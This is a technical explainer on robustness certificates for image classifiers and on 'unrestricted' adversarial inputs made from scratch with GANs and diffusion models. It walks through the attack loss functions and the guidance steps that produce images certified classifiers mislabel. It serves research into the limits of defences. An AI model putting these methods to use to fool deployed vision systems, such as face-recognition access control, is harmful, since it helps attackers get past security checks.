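# Adversarial inputs made from scratch, and what robustness certificates assume about where inputs come from

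## What a robustness certificate guarantees

In machine learning, a robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer to every input within a stated distance of a given input. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might take the pixel values of a photograph and return "school bus" or "ostrich". *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the weakness that certificates respond to, which is that an attacker can usually make a neural network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Many groups proposed defences that seemed to work, but stronger attacks then broke many of them. A certificate covers all changes up to a given size, including those that no attacker has tried.

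### The usual attacker

In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a trained model an input meant to cause an error, without changing the model itself. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, and from model theft, where the attacker queries the model to train a copy.

Most work on certificates concerns a restricted version of this attack. The attacker receives a natural input, meaning one that comes from the system's ordinary source without an attacker's influence, and may change it by at most ε. Researchers measure the change with a norm, a formula that combines the changes to all the pixel values into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values normally run from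 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value in the image move by up to 8 of the original steps. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8, measured in the same steps.

The choice of norm matters because which images count as close depends on it. Goodfellow compared pictures of handwritten digits. Random noise that left a 4 perfectly recognisable put it at an ℓ2 distance of 4.8 from the clean picture, while the nearest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart. An ℓ2 limit large enough to include the noisy 4 would therefore also include pictures of other digits, for which the classifier should give a different answer. Under ℓ∞ the order was sensible, with the noisy 4 at 0.3 from the clean picture and the nearest pair 0.76 apart.

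According to Goodfellow, researchers restrict the attacker to small changes mostly because this makes labelling easier. Scoring a classifier on an input requires knowing the right answer, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If the change is too small to alter what the picture shows, the original label still applies. He calls the resulting contest a "toy game". It suits basic research because its rules are clear and defenders find it extremely hard to win, but he warns against treating it as a model of real threats, since in most settings an attacker doesn't have to start from a natural input.

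### What the proof covers

For a classifier f and an input x, a certificate proves that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x, where r is the certified radius. The definition doesn't mention the correct label, so a certificate can be valid even when f(x) is wrong.

Certified answers are often wrong, even when there is no attacker. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, certified a classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. They obtained certificates for 70.06% of the images, but only 56.08% had both a certificate and the right label, so about one certified answer in five was wrong. Researchers normally report the second figure, called certified accuracy at ε, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius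 is at least ε.

An input without a certificate may or may not be stable. Most methods are sound but incomplete, meaning they never certify an unstable point but may fail to certify a stable one. The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be large. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a network on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Under strong attacks limited to 2/255 in ℓ∞, the network labelled 72.41% of the test images correctly, but their verification program certified none of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

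### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the method that scales best to large networks. It turns any existing classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to give after Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ is added independently to each pixel value of x.

Call that label A. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that f labels a noisy copy A, and pB an upper bound on the probability of any other single label. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A for every input at an ℓ2 distance of less than R from x, where

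R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. The difference is about 4.65, and a quarter of that gives R ≈ 1.16. Within that radius, 1,000 pixels can each change by about 9 steps.

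The noisy copies of x form a cloud of points around x. If the attacker shifts x by δ, the cloud moves with it, and when δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The shift changes the weight on each point but not the label f gives it, which limits how far the share labelled A can fall. Among all base classifiers that label 99% of the old cloud A, the worst is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the new cloud A. In the worked case, a shift of length 1 leaves Φ(2.326 − 2), or about 63%, so A still wins. At a length of 1.16 the share falls to one half, and the guarantee ends. The argument uses nothing about f except the two probabilities, so the design and size of the network do not matter. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius follows from those two numbers alone.

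Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so they are estimated by sampling. In the 2019 experiments, the procedure drew 100 noisy copies to guess A, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and took one minus that bound as pB. If the bound on pA was not above one half, the procedure abstained (gave no answer). A smoothing certificate therefore has a small chance of being false, at most 0.1% in these experiments. Sampling also limits the radius, because a finite sample cannot show that pA equals 1. Even if every copy gets the label A, certifying a radius of 4σ at this confidence takes roughly 100,000 copies.

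*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracy on ImageNet for a smoothing method in which a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The results, in per cent, are as follows.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
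| σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

In 2019 the best figures of Cohen and colleagues were 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0, so there has been real but not dramatic progress since. Adding more noise makes larger radii provable but lowers ordinary accuracy. The figure at radius 2.0 is zero because the number of samples limits the provable radius. With the 10,000 copies per image that Sun and colleagues used, that limit is about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ = 0.5.

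### Certificates without sampling

Bound propagation does not rely on chance. It replaces each pixel value with a range and computes the resulting ranges through the network, one layer at a time. Mao and colleagues give a toy network that computes y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, ReLU turns that into a range from 0 to 2, and y must lie between 0 and 2. In a real classifier, the same method gives a lower bound on the score of the predicted label and upper bounds on the other scores. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, no input in the range can change the predicted label. The computed ranges can be wider than the true ones because simple ranges don't record how quantities depend on each other (if x lies between −1 and 1, x − x comes out as anything from −2 to 2). The excess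 grows with depth, so researchers have to train networks specially to keep the ranges tight. With this approach, Mao and colleagues' best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 64.41% at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255 and 35.41% at 8/255. Those two networks had ordinary accuracies of 78.82% and 54.28%, compared with 91.27% after standard training.

A related approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is K and the output of a two-class network is m away from the decision boundary, no input change smaller than m/K can change the predicted class. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built such networks with up to two billion parameters and reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, compared with 52.4% for smoothing in the table above. The comparison is rough because the models differ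 in many other ways, but deterministic guarantees still seem to come with considerably lower accuracy.

### Before deployment and in service

Researchers computed the certificates behind all these percentages beforehand, on clean test inputs with known labels. If future inputs come from the same source as the test set, and an attacker may change each of them by at most 0.5, then a classifier with 64.4% certified accuracy at 0.5 should label at least about 64% of them correctly, whatever the attack. This forecast also has sampling error. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so the standard error is about two percentage points.

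The other use is in service, where the system computes a certificate for each input that arrives, uses the answer if the certificate reaches the required radius r, and abstains otherwise. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use. The defender holds only the received input x̃, which may already be altered, and has neither the clean input x nor its label, so the reasoning goes from x̃ back to x, the reverse of the test-set case. The certificate shows that the answer is constant within r of x̃. If x̃ came from some clean x by a change of at most r, then x lies inside that region, and the model would have given x the same answer. This reversal works for distances because they are the same in both directions, but if an attacker can insert words into a text, the defender has to certify against deletions. The defender learns only that if there was a clean input within r, the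 attack did not change the model's answer to it. That answer may have been wrong all along, and for an input made from scratch there may be no clean input to compare with.

The two uses also give different numbers. Suppose a clean image has a certified radius of 0.7 and an attacker moves it by 0.5. The answer is guaranteed not to change, but the moved image's own certified radius may be only 0.2, in which case a system that requires 0.5 will abstain. To guarantee a certified answer under attack, the clean image needs a radius of at least twice the attacker's limit. In the table's first row, this lowers the share of images that qualify from 64.4% to 52.4%, ignoring sampling error. An attacker who gains from refusals could exploit this difference.

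The other obstacle is the amount of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that their smoothing baseline needs 2,000 runs of the network per image. Their substitute needs only one run for the certification step once the system has chosen a label, but its guarantee is weaker. Over many inputs, the system approves an attack-flipped answer at most 5% of the time on average. To prove even that, they have to assume that the hidden clean input behind each received one comes from the same distribution as a calibration set the defender collected.

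### From a model to a system

Engineers who have to show that a system is safe or secure enough to use often write an assurance case, which sets out a claim about the system, the argument for it, the supporting evidence, and the assumptions under which that evidence counts. Suppose the claim is that no outsider can get through a door controlled by a face-recognition camera. A certificate is evidence for one step of the argument, that small changes to a particular array of pixel values do not change the network's answer. The argument also needs reasons to believe that outsiders cannot make larger changes, that nobody has poisoned the training data, and that the door stays shut when the network abstains. Goodfellow points out that a real attacker can look for a single input that the network gets wrong and send it every time, so certified accuracy, an average over inputs that the attacker did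 not choose, does not estimate how often such an attacker succeeds. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that certification falls short of establishing security even for the model alone, and a whole system gives attackers more ways in. The assurance case would also have to state the assumption that every input reaching the model is a natural one changed by at most ε, for which the certificate supplies no evidence.

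## What makes an adversarial input unrestricted

An attacker can fool a classifier without editing an existing photograph. A new picture, a new object held up to the camera, or a screen of coloured static will work if the classifier gives it the label the attacker wants. In 2018, two groups of researchers began using the name "unrestricted adversarial examples" for attacks with no limit on distance from an original image. Both groups' definitions included new pictures but excluded static.

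### Two sets of errors

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) defined the usual attack and the wider one as sets of images in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let I be the set of all digital images under consideration, and let f be a classifier that gives each of them one of K labels. An oracle o, which stands for human judgement, gives the correct labels, but only for images in a subset O of I. Song and colleagues describe O as all the images that look realistic to people. T is a set of test images inside O.

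The perturbation-based adversarial examples are the set

P = {x ∈ O : some x′ ∈ T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)}.

An image belongs to P if it lies within ε of a test image that the classifier labels correctly, has the same right label as that test image, and gets a different label from the classifier. The unrestricted adversarial examples are the set

U = {x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x)}.

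Every member of P is an image in O that the classifier mislabels. This is the only condition for belonging to U, so P is a subset of U. The reverse doesn't hold, because a mislabelled image with no test image within ε belongs to U but not to P.

Certificates can make P empty while leaving most of U unchanged. Suppose the classifier has a certified radius of at least ε at every test image it labels correctly. Then no image within ε of those test images can get a different label, so P is empty. The certificates don't cover images further away, where Song and colleagues searched for attacks on certified classifiers and had a high success rate.

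The definition of U doesn't require an attacker, so it includes every ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Goodfellow prefers a definition based on intent, under which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The attacker need not succeed, he notes, because otherwise every classifier would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples. His example is an unaltered phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he took to find a context strange enough to fool a vision model. The model's only tag for it was "material".

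The attacker matters in a security claim, so "unrestricted adversarial input" here means any input that an attacker supplies to cause an error, whether or not it is near a natural input. An "input made from scratch" is one that the attacker did not produce by editing a natural input. Song and colleagues' set U is still useful because it lists inputs that will produce a wrong answer if an attacker can submit them.

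### What the attacker starts from

The attacker usually faces some constraints, although the word "unrestricted" may suggest there are none. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguished five action spaces, meaning sets of inputs that an attacker may submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Starting point the attacker did not choose? |
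|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | The given input, with changes that a person cannot detect | Yes |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The given input, with any changes that keep its content, such as who is in the picture | Yes |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | No |
| Content-constrained input | Anything with the required content, such as a picture of some cat or a program that still works as malware | No |
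| Unconstrained input | Anything | No |

In the rows marked "yes", the attacker must work from a random draw from the ordinary data. Gilmer and colleagues point out that earlier research on spam filters made the same distinction. A spammer who must deliver a particular message starts from that message, while one who only needs to get some advertisement through can write a new one. The attacker in most work on certificates belongs in the top row, with the limit ε as a proxy for what a person can detect.

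A starting point restricts an attacker only if it matters to the defender. Someone who wears a mask to get past a face-recognition camera starts, in a sense, from their own face. But the camera never records that face without the mask, so the distance between the masked and unmasked faces is irrelevant. Gilmer and colleagues would therefore let this attacker submit any face that does not look like a disguise.

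Later papers have used "unrestricted" more loosely. The attack in *Natural Color Fool* (2022) recolours existing images with realistic colours. The changes can be large under any norm, but the attacker still begins with a natural image. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats unrestricted attacks as attempts to produce natural-looking images without a norm limit, and proposes a procedure for checking with human volunteers whether they succeed. The follow-up, *SCOOTER* (2025), collected more than 30,000 ratings and found that people could easily tell authentic images from modified ones, although earlier papers had claimed that the changes were imperceptible. The attacks it tested therefore don't belong in the top row of the table, but they may still count as content-preserving, which is all an attacker needs for many purposes.

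### A contest with no distance limit

The other 2018 definition comes from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues), which proposed a public contest with prize money. A model would label each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers would get the model's full code and could submit any images, up to ten a day. To break a model, an attacker would need an image that every human judge called an obvious bird and the model labeled a bicycle, or the reverse. The model could abstain on any attack image without penalty, but it would have to label 80% of a private set of clean images correctly, so it could not abstain on everything. The first model to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money.

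The organisers wanted entrants to pass a warm-up round of three fixed attacks first. Two of the attacks made small changes to pixel values, and the third rotated and shifted the image. According to the contest's GitHub repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model in December 2019 that scored 100% against all three attacks when allowed to decline a fifth of the images. The organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest in April 2020, according to a status note preserved by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

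The contest phase seems never to have started. The repository still describes it as upcoming, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* entry, updated in December 2025, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. One visitor opened a discussion titled "Has this contest been abandoned ?" The perfect score is weak evidence about unrestricted attacks, because every attack in the warm-up started from a given image and followed a fixed recipe.

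### Three kinds of distance

The phrase "far from the data", which people often use to describe inputs made from scratch, has at least three meanings. An input can be far from the data in one sense and near it in another.

Certificates normally use pixel distance, measured by a norm. Perceptual distance is how different two images look to a person. A small rotation changes many pixel values by a large amount, especially along edges, but hardly changes what a person sees. The GitHub leaderboard for the warm-up to the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge included a baseline network trained to withstand small pixel changes on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had to tell two kinds of digit apart. It classified every clean image correctly, but none when the attacker could choose the rotation and shift.

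Whether an input has low probability under the data distribution depends only on the input and the distribution, so no second image is needed for comparison. For continuous data, low probability usually means low probability density, but in high dimensions an input can have high density and still be atypical. For example, if a source produces 784 independent numbers, each from the standard normal distribution, the density is highest when all the numbers are zero, which practically never happens. Typical samples lie at a distance of about √784 = 28 from that point, where the density is lower by a factor of e³⁹², or about 10¹⁷⁰. For photographs, nobody knows the true distribution, so any density has to come from a model fitted to examples.

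An attacker can also stay close to the data in all three senses. Brown and colleagues list guess-and-check among the known attacks. The attacker tries many inputs that seem likely to cause an error and keeps one that does. If the inputs are ordinary photographs, so is the one the attacker keeps.

### How much space the balls fill

In pixel distance, the set of all inputs within ε of an image is called a ball, whatever its shape. A calculation on MNIST shows how little of the input space such balls cover. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, every value may move by 0.1 in either direction, so the ball is a cube with sides of length 0.2. Its volume is 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, while the whole input space has volume 1. There are 60,000 training images, and together their balls fill at most

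60,000 × 0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵⁴⁴,

which is a little less than 10⁻⁵⁴³. The true share is smaller still, because the balls may overlap and because they stick out of the permitted range wherever a pixel is already fully black or white. Larger balls help less than one might expect. Even with a limit of 0.3 the upper bound is only about 10⁻¹⁶⁹.

The calculation shows that certificates around the training images leave the classifier's answers unconstrained on nearly all possible arrays. It doesn't show that certificates protect almost nothing, or that an attacker can find adversarial inputs almost anywhere, because natural images also fill almost none of the space. Even if there were 10¹⁰⁰ different natural images of digits, many more than people could ever write, the balls around them would fill at most 10⁻⁴⁴⁸ of the space. A point chosen uniformly at random is almost certain to look like static,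 and neither users nor attackers choose their inputs that way. Estimating how often an input that somebody actually sends will fall outside the balls requires measurements on real images.

### Where fresh natural images fall

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image in several collections to the nearest training image of a different class. The distances were much larger than the usual values of ε, so the balls around images of one class contained no test images of another.

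That leaves open whether a test image falls inside a ball around a training image of its own class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) partly answers this by giving each test image the label of its nearest training image in ℓ∞ distance and counting how often that label was wrong. The table combines these counts with Yang and colleagues' distances. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

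| Collection | Usual ε | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Test images whose nearest training image is of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 | 21.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 | 81.77% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 | 78.85% |

(Park and colleagues head the last column "accuracy", but their text treats the figures as error rates. The other reading is hard to believe, since it would mean that raw pixel comparison can sort CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes, correctly 95% of the time.)

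No CIFAR-10 test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. So if a test image's nearest training image belongs to another class, every training image is at least 0.220 away. That is more than seven times the usual ε, so the test image lies outside the ε-ball around every training image. This is true of about 82% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and the same reasoning covers about 79% of Restricted ImageNet.

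The argument shows that 21% of the MNIST test images lie outside the balls. For the rest, the nearest training image shows the same digit, and neither paper gives the distance to it, but most of them probably lie outside the balls too. Two images are within 0.1 in ℓ∞ only if they differ by at most about 25 brightness steps at each of the 784 pixels, and moving the edge of a pen stroke by one pixel is enough to exceed that. Duplicate images are an exception. Yang and colleagues found three duplicate pairs in Restricted ImageNet, and *OCCAM* (2024) reports four duplicates with conflicting labels among 40,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

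Replacing pixel distance with a measure closer to perception doesn't obviously help. A common substitute is the distance between features, the numbers that a trained network computes in its inner layers. *OCCAM* compared classes in the feature spaces of three networks and found that images of different classes were typically well separated there too. But as with pixels, a gap between classes doesn't mean that a new image will be near an existing image of its own class.

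A defender can't recognise an attacker's input by its distance from known images. A rule that rejected every input more than ε from all CIFAR-10 training images would reject at least four in five honest users, and it would still accept every attacker who stayed within ε of a training image.

Yang and colleagues measured these gaps for a different purpose, to show that accuracy and robustness are compatible, but their proof is also relevant to inputs made from scratch. Suppose natural images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives every input the class of the nearest possible natural image. A natural image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. This ideal classifier is therefore right on every natural input and on every edit smaller than r. But it also labels every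 other array of pixels, including static, and it labels new pictures by pixel distance, which Park and colleagues' error rates suggest is a poor guide to content. Even a classifier that handles every small edit correctly would therefore leave an attacker many other inputs to try.

### Four inputs under the definitions

Suppose an honest user sends a new photograph of a street. It is a natural input because of how it was made, even if it lies outside every ball around a training image. A certificate needs the assumption that the received input lies within ε of some natural input, whether or not anyone has collected that input. An unaltered photograph meets this condition because it is at distance zero from itself. If the classifier gets it wrong, the photograph belongs to Song and colleagues' set U, but under Goodfellow's definition the mistake is an ordinary error with no adversary involved.

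Song and colleagues give the example of an attacker who might prefer to manufacture a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an existing one. Its lettering or size can differ from the standard sign, provided people still read it as a stop sign. The camera records the sign faithfully and nobody alters the pixels afterwards, but the photograph is not a natural input because the attacker chose what the camera would record. A photograph that the classifier misreads belongs to U but normally not to P, because no test image is within ε of it. In Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, it is a content-constrained input, and it must also be non-suspicious if the attacker worries about passers-by.

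A fooling image is an image with no recognisable content that a classifier labels with high confidence. Brown and colleagues cite a 2015 paper on such images by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune as evidence that a classifier's confidence is no protection. Static that a network labels a school bus does not look realistic to anyone, so it lies outside O, and U excludes it. But it fits the definition based on intent if that label counts as a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues classify it as an unconstrained input. They also mention an audio counterpart, recordings that people cannot understand but voice assistants execute as commands.

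AI-generated pictures made without any intent to deceive are the hardest inputs to categorize. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a school bus and uploads the result. The picture has a correct label, but whether it is a natural input depends on the system. A website that regularly receives generated pictures should count it as one, while it would be out of place among a roadside camera's inputs. Now suppose someone else generates thousands of school buses and keeps the one that the classifier labels an ostrich. That file could be identical, pixel for pixel, to one that an innocent user uploaded. No test that examines only the pixels can separate the two, because they differ only in who chose the picture and why.

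### Inputs with no correct label

In the first, second and fourth of these cases, the input has a correct label, so researchers can count the classifier's errors once people have supplied that label. Song and colleagues showed each attack image to five paid workers and took the majority vote, with an "N/A" button for images that looked illegitimate or fitted no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the official label 99.6% of the time. Brown and colleagues required unanimity and discarded ambiguous images. Even so, people who read the contest rules had trouble telling which images counted as unambiguous. Discussion titles listed on Ecosyste.ms include questions about what counts as occluded and whether a "depiction" of a bird is a "picture" of one.

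Every label is wrong for a fooling image. The classifier in Song and colleagues' definitions must choose one of K labels, so it cannot respond correctly to any input outside O, and nearly all of the input space, by volume, is outside O. To respond sensibly, a classifier needs an extra option, either abstention or a class for "none of these". Brown and colleagues let models abstain, but did not test this on images that fit no label. Eligible attacks had to show an obvious bird or bicycle, so a model that confidently classified static as a bird could still have won the prize.

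## Generating inputs from scratch against certified classifiers

Attacking a classifier with images made from scratch requires a supply of new images of a chosen class and a way to find the ones the classifier gets wrong. In 2018, Song and colleagues used an image generator for both and tested the resulting images on two certified classifiers.

### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues used a generator from an AC-GAN, a variant of the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The discriminator is trained to distinguish these images from real ones, and the generator is trained to make that harder. In an AC-GAN, the generator also takes a class label, so the attacker can request an image of a 7, for example. An auxiliary classifier is trained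 to predict the labels of real and generated images, and its predictions are used to train the generator to produce images that match the requested label.

The attacker then leaves the finished generator alone and searches over latent codes. The search begins with a random code z⁰ and the class s that the picture should show. It changes the code in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss

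L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Finding that direction requires full access to the classifier under attack. Let g(z, s) be the image that the generator makes from code z and class s, and let f(t | x) be the confidence that the attacked classifier gives to label t on image x.

The first term is L₀ = −log f(t | g(z, s)), where t is the wrong label the attacker wants. It falls as the classifier becomes more confident in t. If any wrong label will do, the attacker replaces f(t | ·) with the classifier's highest confidence in any label other than s.

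The second term is L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − δ, 0), where m is the length of the code. It penalizes each number in the code only for moving more than δ from its random starting value. This makes different starting codes lead to different pictures, when the search might otherwise arrive at the same one for a given class every time.

The third term, L₂ = −log c(s | g(z, s)), falls as the auxiliary classifier c assigns a higher probability to the picture still showing class s. Song and colleagues hoped that the two classifiers would make fairly unrelated mistakes, so that a picture misclassified by f but classified correctly by c would probably look right to a person. However, their table of settings gives λ₂ as zero in all the MNIST attacks, so nothing in those searches directly penalised a picture for turning into a different digit.

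### The test on MNIST

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang developed one of the two certified classifiers, and Zico Kolter and Eric Wong developed the other. For each classifier, Song and colleagues made 1,000 images of each digit, aiming for any wrong label. An image counted as a success if most of its five paid labellers saw the intended digit. The results, in per cent, are as follows.

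| Certified classifier | Attack images accepted as the intended digit | Accepted when the digit was 1 | Accepted when the digit was 8 | Upper bound on error under edits of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang | 86.6 | 48.3 | 96.8 | 35.0 |
| Kolter and Wong | 88.8 | 57.3 | 96.3 | 5.8 |

The 88.8% and 5.8% figures can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The 5.8% is a share of dataset images, and no attacker who changes those images by at most 0.1 in ℓ∞ can cause errors on more than that share. The paper says in one place that these bounds hold for training images and in another that they hold for test images. The 88.8% is a share of generated images that the classifier had already mislabelled, because the search discards all others. It measures how often people agreed that the classifier was wrong, not how likely a search is to succeed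 or how many random starts a typical success takes.

None of these errors contradicts a certificate, because each accepted attack image must be more than 0.1 away from every correctly labelled, certified image of the same digit. Song and colleagues say their attack doesn't break the defence, because it belongs to a different threat model.

A second experiment is more useful because it measured the two certified classifiers' ordinary accuracy on a set of legible digits that nobody had selected for fooling them. The images were made against another network, which had been trained on attacked images but had no certificate, and only those that people accepted were kept. The Kolter and Wong classifier's accuracy was 98.2% on ordinary digits and 84.3% on the generated ones, and it fell to 63.0% when the attack could also add noise of up to 0.3 to each pixel. The other certified classifier's accuracy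 fell from 95.8% to 77.1% without the noise and 78.1% with it. Some of the loss may come from odd handwriting, as every image had already fooled one network.

### Would a larger edit do as well?

An attacker can also leave the certified region by editing an existing image more heavily. Song and colleagues raised the limit on a standard pixel attack until it succeeded about as often as their generated images, which took an ℓ∞ limit of 0.31 against the first classifier and 0.2 against the second. They then showed people pairs of images, one from the dataset and one from an attack, and asked which was artificial. People picked out the heavily edited images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time and the generated ones 76.8% and 78.2% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Because people could still usually spot the generated digits, they would suit an attacker who only has to produce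 a readable digit better than one who has to avoid suspicion.

Song and colleagues also suggest why the search works. If the classifier's score depends roughly linearly on the latent code, changing each of the code's m numbers slightly in the harmful direction changes the score by an amount that grows with m, so many tiny changes can add up to a new label. Researchers had already given the same explanation for small pixel edits.

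The paper argues that the picture tends to keep its content while the label changes because a generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. Under certain assumptions, generators are less sensitive to small changes in their input than classifiers are, so when the requested class and the predicted label disagree, the classifier is more likely to be wrong than the generator. The proof treats the sensitivities as bounded, independent random numbers, which is a strong assumption about trained networks. The argument also fits the digit 1 poorly, since people rejected more than half of the supposed 1s made against the first classifier.

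### Cars and cats against a smoothed classifier

The two certified classifiers in this test worked only on small pictures. Randomized smoothing works on the larger pictures in ImageNet. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues tested it with generated pictures of cars and cats. Their generator, StyleGAN, has two sets of internal controls. The style variables affect large features, such as the camera's viewpoint, the furniture and the colours in a picture of a bedroom, and the noise variables affect fine detail.

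The attack starts with a randomly generated picture and changes one set of controls in small steps. If the goal is any misclassification, it steers towards the label to which the classifier initially gave the lowest probability, and usually succeeds within 2 to 10 steps. The attack does not limit how much the pixels may change. It can also start from a photograph, by first finding control settings that nearly reproduce it.

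For the certified test, Poursaeed and colleagues used a version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, smoothed with noise of σ = 0.5. They grouped the relevant ImageNet labels so that any suitable kind of car or cat counted as correct. The smoothed classifier was right on 63.1% of clean images, 37.8% of images with altered noise variables and 21.7% of those with altered style variables. With 400 images of each attacked kind, the standard errors are 2 to 2.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the drops.

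Poursaeed and colleagues don't say explicitly which network these images were made to fool, only that each search stopped as soon as "the model" was fooled. If that model had been the smoothed classifier, it should have mislabelled nearly all of the finished images, but it mislabelled 62% and 78% of them. More likely, the images came from the paper's main experiments on cars and cats, which attacked an ordinary Inception-v3 network. If so, an attack aimed directly at the smoothed classifier should fool it more often. The paper reports only accuracy, so its results don't show how often the smoothed classifier certified a wrong answer.

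The attack images nearly always kept their intended content. Three workers labelled each of 2,400 style-based and 2,400 noise-based images, which covered ten types of scene as well as cars and cats. The majority agreed with the intended label for 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. Asked whether images were real or generated, workers called 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based attack images and 70.8% of the style-based ones. The attacks therefore added little to the share of StyleGAN images that workers already judged to be generated.

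Adding such images to the training data helps a classifier resist similar ones. In the scene classification task, retraining raised accuracy from 0% to 78.4% on attack images and from 88.9% to 89.5% on clean images. When Poursaeed and colleagues also retrained classifiers on images made with the 2018 method, accuracy on clean images fell by a little over one percentage point. Retraining does not guarantee that a classifier will resist images from another generator, or from a new search with the same one.

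### How diffusion models took over

A GAN produces its picture in one pass, so an attacker can influence the result only through the latent code. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *AdvDiff* that this is why GAN attacks often spoil the picture. The generator has learned to handle random codes, but the attack gives it codes chosen to fool the classifier. The codes are also short, so a small change can alter the whole image. The picture may become distorted, or it may turn into a picture of the class the attacker wanted the classifier to name. In the second case the classifier is right and the attack has failed, but an automatic count records a success.

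A diffusion model begins with pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, until a picture remains. A class label or a text prompt tells it what the picture should show. An attacker can therefore intervene many times, with small changes to the half-finished picture. In Dai and colleagues' method, the change after each step is

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² s ∇ log p(a | xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ₋₁ is the picture after the step, and p(a | xₜ₋₁) is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the wrong label a. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in pixel space that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest, s is a strength the attacker chooses, and σₜ is the size of the noise at that step. The diffusion model is still instructed to draw the original class, so later steps tend to remove changes that look unnatural, but natural-looking changes that mislead the classifier can survive.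 After finishing a picture, the attacker can also use the classifier's response to adjust the initial noise and run the process again. The attacker can do all this with a public diffusion model, without retraining it.

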